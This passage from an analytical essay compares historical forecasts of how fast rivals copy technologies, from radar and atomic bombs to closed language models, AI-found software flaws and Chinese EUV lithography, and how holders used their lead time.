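An open release in April would probably have helped attackers more than defenders, at least for the first months. Defenders would have benefited too, including thousands of small projects that never got into Glasswing, but repairs were held up by the need for human review rather than a lack of models. By November Anthropic had more than 30,000 suspected flaws waiting for a person to look at them, and giving every maintainer the model would have lengthened that list much faster than it produced patches. An attacker needs only one working exploit, and doesn't have to check thousands of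 findings or write a fix that breaks nothing else.

Open-weight models have since reached about the same level, and AISI points out that nobody can withdraw them. Stamos told Platformer in April that the best hope was a "huge but finite pool" of flaws that defenders could eventually empty. A month after Moonshot published its weights, it is too early to know what attackers will do with them. Attackers have fewer flaws to find than they would have had in April, mainly because large companies with engineers to write their own patches have fixed flaws in their software. Maintainers of open-source projects still had 4,458 reported flaws to fix two days before the weights came out.

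## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Forecasters erred in both directions across the eight cases. The CIA expected the Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came, while North Korea took about four times as long to test an ICBM as the Rumsfeld Commission had allowed. The table gives one forecast per case, chosen because it was influential or because it gave a date that can be scored fairly.

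| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Error ratio | Replication | Main use of the lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime radar | Germany needs two years to develop a radar from a captured magnetron | Test sets after 13 months, front-line sets after about two years | 1.9 for test sets, about 1 for front-line sets | Aided: captured set | Bombing Germany, developing better radar |
| Soviet atomic bomb | CIA, July 1948: most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 | 4.3 | Aided: spies, German specialists | Making more bombs |
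| Hydrogen bomb and later nuclear states | McNamara, February 1963: India could test in four to five years | May 1974 | About 0.4 | Aided: Canadian reactor | Treaties, inspections, export controls |
| Long-range missiles | Rumsfeld Commission, July 1998: North Korea within five years of deciding | Flight tests in 2017 | About 0.26, if it had decided by 1998 | Aided: Soviet missile technology | Building interceptors |
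| Secret cryptography | No dated forecast | Outsiders caught up after 2 to 16 years | None | Independent | Strengthening public standards |
| Undisclosed software flaws | "Nobody but us", with no date | Outsiders found half of one group's flaws within five years | None | Independent, but EternalBlue leaked | Spying |
| Closed language models | Cottier, late 2022: an open developer can match the best models within a year | 16 months for GPT-4 | 0.75 at most | Independent for GPT-4, possibly aided for o1 | Selling access, studying misuse |
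| Claude Mythos Preview | Stamos, April 2026: about six months | An open-weight model matched it in simulated attacks after seven months | About 0.9 | No proven aid | Finding and repairing software flaws |

The geometric mean of the six cases with a ratio is about 0.9, counting the radar test sets, so the forecasters had almost no bias in common. Most of the individual forecasts were still far off. The typical error, calculated by inverting every ratio below 1 before averaging, is a factor of about two. The choice of forecasts affects the bias more than the typical error. Using the 1995 intelligence estimate on North Korea instead of the commission's raises the mean to 1.1, but the typical error is still close to a factor of two.

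### How long copying usually takes

Such forecasts can start from research on ordinary industry. The economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner collected data from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms on the legal imitation of 48 new products. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reported that imitation cost on average about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long, measured from the start of research to the first sale.

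Patents often gave little protection. Rivals imitated about 60 percent of the patented products within four years. A patent raised the cost of imitation by less than 20 percent for 23 of 33 products, though it at least doubled the cost for six. Secrecy didn't last long either. In a 1985 paper on 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew how a new product or process worked within about a year.

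Nuclear weapons, by contrast, took longer to copy than to invent. A chapter by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives approximate dates for each program. The United States took three years, from 1942 to 1945. The Soviet Union took four, Britain and France five each, China about nine and India about ten. The later programs took 1.3 to 3.3 times as long as the original, compared with 0.7 times for Mansfield's imitators.

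The most likely reason for the difference is that Mansfield's firms already had laboratories, factories and suppliers for similar products, while a new nuclear state had to build a whole industry. Few later governments spent as freely as the United States did in wartime, so the difference isn't due only to technical difficulty. Copying a language model is more like copying an industrial product, at least for the few laboratories that already have the engineers and computers.

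### What a stolen design is worth

Espionage explains perhaps one or two years of the CIA's nearly four-year error on the Soviet bomb. It explains none of the error on German radar, because the British engineers assumed from the start that Germany would have a captured set. The missile forecasts instead predicted success too early. The Rumsfeld Commission expected rapid progress partly because of foreign help. North Korea and Iran did get help, but neither had an ICBM five years later.

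A rival that steals a good design still has most of the work to do. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and they set out to copy it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, recalled that the information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". Officials asked him why the project needed as many as 70 people, but it eventually needed many times that number.

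Britain had the plans and also more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some of whom wrote a manual from memory. But MacKenzie recounts that none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't dissolve or react with. They also couldn't stop the bomb's explosive charges from shrinking unevenly in their molds, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. In 1944 they had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for both reactors and weapons, but by the start of 1952 the program had over 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

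These troubles support the tacit knowledge explanation. Los Alamos itself began with a plan for 43 people, including five secretaries, and grew to a technical staff of about 3,000. Dennis gives the example of physicists in the 1930s, who often failed to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, unless they had one of the inventor's students with them, even though the inventor's group at Berkeley had published many papers on the machine.

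Some evidence also counts against a strong version of this view. The first test of every overseas bomb program seems to have succeeded, as MacKenzie acknowledges, so inexperience delayed the bombs without making them fail. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

A lack of tacit knowledge slowed the German radar engineers and the first groups that tried to copy GPT-3. The need for tacit knowledge gave EternalBlue almost no protection, because criminals could use the leaked program without understanding how the NSA had written it. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to build the bomb. The weights of a language model are more like EternalBlue, although a thief also needs enough computers to run them.

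### Determination and complexity

The Soviet bomb is the usual example of a determined government beating a forecast. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that copying a rival's weapons has become much harder. They compare Imperial Germany, which built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, with modern China, which has struggled to match American fighter aircraft. In their view, weapons are now so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. China had help from foreign investment, trade and extensive cyberespionage, so if imitation still offered those savings, China should have benefited from them.

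Mauro Gilli explained to Gady (2019), in *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority*, why modern weapons are hard to copy. A modern weapon has hundreds of thousands of components, and an impurity in a turbine blade or the wrong water for rinsing a weld can destroy it. Stolen designs don't contain all of these details and may be out of date. China had worked on fighter jet engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. Gilli thought political scientists put too much weight on political will, because some production skills take a long time to learn however badly a country wants them.

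The political scientist Robert Farley replied in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). The *Dreadnought* combined technologies that already existed, and Japan and the United States had thought of such a ship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. Germany may therefore have succeeded because this ship was easy to copy. Farley thought precision-guided weapons were a better modern comparison, and China seems to have mastered those more readily than stealth. He also argued that the spread of missiles and even nuclear weapons depends mostly on how governments choose to spend their resources.

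India's case supports Farley's argument, since India had the materials for a bomb years before it tested one. Iran's does too, if it has really held back from building an ICBM. North Korea fits the Gillis' argument better, because it plainly wanted long-range missiles and still took nineteen years after the commission's report to get them, although it paused its flight tests for some of that time. Complexity gave the United States a long but temporary lead in stealth fighters. China fielded its own, the J-20, twelve years after the American F-22 entered service, according to Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025).

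Determination better explains which rivals build a technology than how quickly they build it. Even under Stalin's pressure, the Soviet atomic bomb program took a year longer than the American one.

Demonstrating that a technology works helps rivals mainly by persuading them to start, as GPT-3 did for several laboratories. It can also save them effort. MacKenzie writes that Fuchs's material and the published Smyth Report gave the Soviets the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. But the inventors of public-key cryptography outside GCHQ, and the German engineers who thought of radar-jamming foil, needed no demonstration. And few countries have ICBMs, though the world has known since 1957 that they work. A demonstration can't surprise someone who makes a forecast after it, unless they forget to allow for it, as the CIA did with the Soviet bomb.

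### Chip lithography

Everyone knows that extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is possible, but only one company can supply it. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. An EUV machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into a plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius, and mirrors focus the plasma's light. Chipmakers need these machines to make the most advanced chips, including those for AI.

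ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) notes that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked a sale to China in 2019, and ASML has never sold an EUV machine there.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported in December that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year, which produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Former ASML engineers built it, some under false names. About a hundred recent graduates took apart and reassembled components while a camera filmed each desk. The builders salvaged parts from older ASML machines and used restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. Two people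 familiar with the project said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, which agrees with what Dennis found about cyclotrons.

The builders struggled most with optics, particularly with getting anything like the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML, which take months to produce. Salvaged parts may be enough for one prototype but are unlikely to supply a production line.

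China had made some progress by late 2026. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that the EUV prototype had still made no chips, and that Chinese toolmakers were aiming to produce five older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said had 90 percent Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) identified its low power and long-term stability as the main engineering problems. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) found that experts doubted China could develop a viable machine within a decade.

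| Forecaster | Date | Forecast for China |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's chief executive | 2024 | 10 to 15 years behind |
| ASML's chief executive | April 2025 | "Many, many years" to develop EUV |
| Chinese government, as a goal | Reported December 2025 | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 |
| People close to the project | December 2025 | Working chips by 2030, more realistically |
| Dylan Patel, chip analyst | March 2026 | Pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030 |
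| Low and colleagues | June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s |
| Langdao Silex | October 2026 | A commercial light source in three to five years |

It is too early to score these forecasts, and they disagree less than they seem to. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but commercial production with EUV began only in 2019. China could have a pre-commercial machine in 2030, as Patel predicts, and still need most of another decade to reach large-scale production. The 2024 forecast gives no date, because a country that is ten years behind might catch up in five years or never.

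The prototype came much sooner than some people had expected, but it is weak evidence of when Chinese factories will use EUV. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips. At the same pace, China would produce commercial chips with EUV in about 2043. If China needed only 70 percent of ASML's time, like Mansfield's imitators, the date would be about 2037 or 2038, close to the forecast by Low and colleagues. If it took a third longer than ASML, as the Soviets did with the bomb compared with the Americans, the date would be 2049. These calculations are rough, since Mansfield's figure covers all of development and not just the years after a prototype, but they differ by more than a decade depending on the comparison used.

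Scarce machines and materials gave the holder much of its lead in the atomic bomb and GPT-3 cases, but a long lead doesn't require them. IBM and the NSA kept a method of attacking ciphers to themselves for sixteen years, longer than the American nuclear monopoly lasted, though anyone with a computer and the right idea could have found it. A shortage can mislead forecasters who don't know its size. The CIA was right that the Soviets were short of uranium, but it overestimated the shortage, which produced the largest error ratio in the comparison.

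### Forecasters with a stake

Many of the forecasters wanted a particular answer, and most of those who did gave that answer. General Groves, who wanted to rely on the American bomb, predicted a long monopoly, while the Chicago scientists, who wanted international control, predicted a short one. The engineers who wanted to fly the magnetron over Germany gave a reassuring estimate of two years for Germany to copy it. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, predicted a larger Soviet missile force than the other agencies did.

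The Chicago scientists and the radar engineers were close to right, while Groves and the Air Force were badly wrong. The CIA's analysts had no obvious interest in a late Soviet bomb, but their forecast was much worse than the Chicago scientists'. A forecaster's interests are a good reason to check the argument, but they don't show whether the predicted date is too early or too late.

The same caution applies to announcements from the rival. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that China may be publicizing its prototypes to persuade the United States that export restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-backed projects have to show results and attract money.

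The rival's commitment fits the ratios better than the forecaster's interests do. Forecasts were too long for the Soviet and Chinese bombs, which large, well-funded programs were already pursuing. They were too short for India, which hadn't decided to build a bomb, and for Iran's ICBM. The AI forecasts are a partial exception, because they were slightly too short even though rivals were working as fast as they could, but they were also among the most accurate. Cottier and Stamos could look at several recent copies of closed models, whereas the CIA in 1948 had never seen a second country build an atomic bomb.

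### How holders spent the time

Holders used their lead time for many things besides defense, such as making more weapons, spying and selling products. The defenses that they or others considered ranged from ones that were ready years in advance to ones that were never built.

| Defense | Task and owner | Capacity to do it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network to detect Soviet nuclear tests | Clear task, assigned to the air force in 1947 | Enough: filters on regular weather flights | In time, by a few months |
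| Stronger DES tables, corrected SHA | Clear task for the designers | Enough: they could change the design | In time, by years |
| Software repairs after Mythos Preview | Clear task, shared among Anthropic, its partners and outside maintainers | Enough at some large companies, too little in open-source projects | Partly in time |
| British and German defenses against foil | Known need, low priority until mid-1943 | Some: engineers had promising methods | Late |
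| Patch for EternalBlue | Microsoft's task, once it knew of the flaw | Enough to write the patch, not to get every user to install it | Late for many users |
| Missile interceptors | Clear task, with an agency of their own | Plenty of money, no proven design | 13 years before North Korea's ICBM tests, still unreliable |
| Dispersal of American cities | Proposed by scientists, no owner | Far too little, at $20 billion a year | Not built |
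| Detector for text written by GPT-2 | Clear task for OpenAI | Too little: 95 percent accuracy against the 99.9 percent needed | No adequate detector |

Having a clear task and someone responsible for it helped but wasn't enough. Nobody was responsible for dispersing American cities, and the dispersal never began. The people responsible for the interceptors and the GPT-2 detector didn't know how to make them work well enough. The interceptors also show that an early start can be wasted, since the United States spent part of its thirteen years fixing them.

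The two clearest successes were also small jobs. The correction to SHA rotated some bits by one place, and the detection network put filters on aircraft that were already flying. Moving a city's factories or repairing thousands of programs is a different kind of work, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole difference to better management. Eight defenses are too few to separate the effect of a clear owner from that of an easy task.

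Defense was much easier when the people who knew the secret could also make the repair. IBM's cryptographers discovered an attack and designed DES to resist it without having to tell anyone outside a small group. In Germany, Göring's ban on discussing foil probably kept the problem from the radar engineers who could have solved it. The NSA likewise kept flaws in American security products secret from the companies that made them. All three holders had time to prepare a defense, but only IBM's designers could use that time fully without giving up some secrecy.

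Anthropic did report flaws to the people who could fix them, but it reported open-source flaws about seven times as fast as maintainers fixed them, so more time alone would not clear the backlog. Volunteer projects usually can't assign more engineers to repairs the way a large company can.

Accurate forecasts didn't lead to better preparation. The CIA's predicted date for the Soviet bomb was almost four years too late, but the detection network was ready because the air force had been responsible for it since 1947. Stamos's forecast of six months was nearly right, yet software makers had fixed only 12 percent of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported when the time ran out. A forecast date matters more when a defense needs years of testing and the holder of the technology has to decide when to stop testing and start building. The 1998 forecast did harm in such a case because it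 gave American officials a reason to install interceptors before they had a working design.
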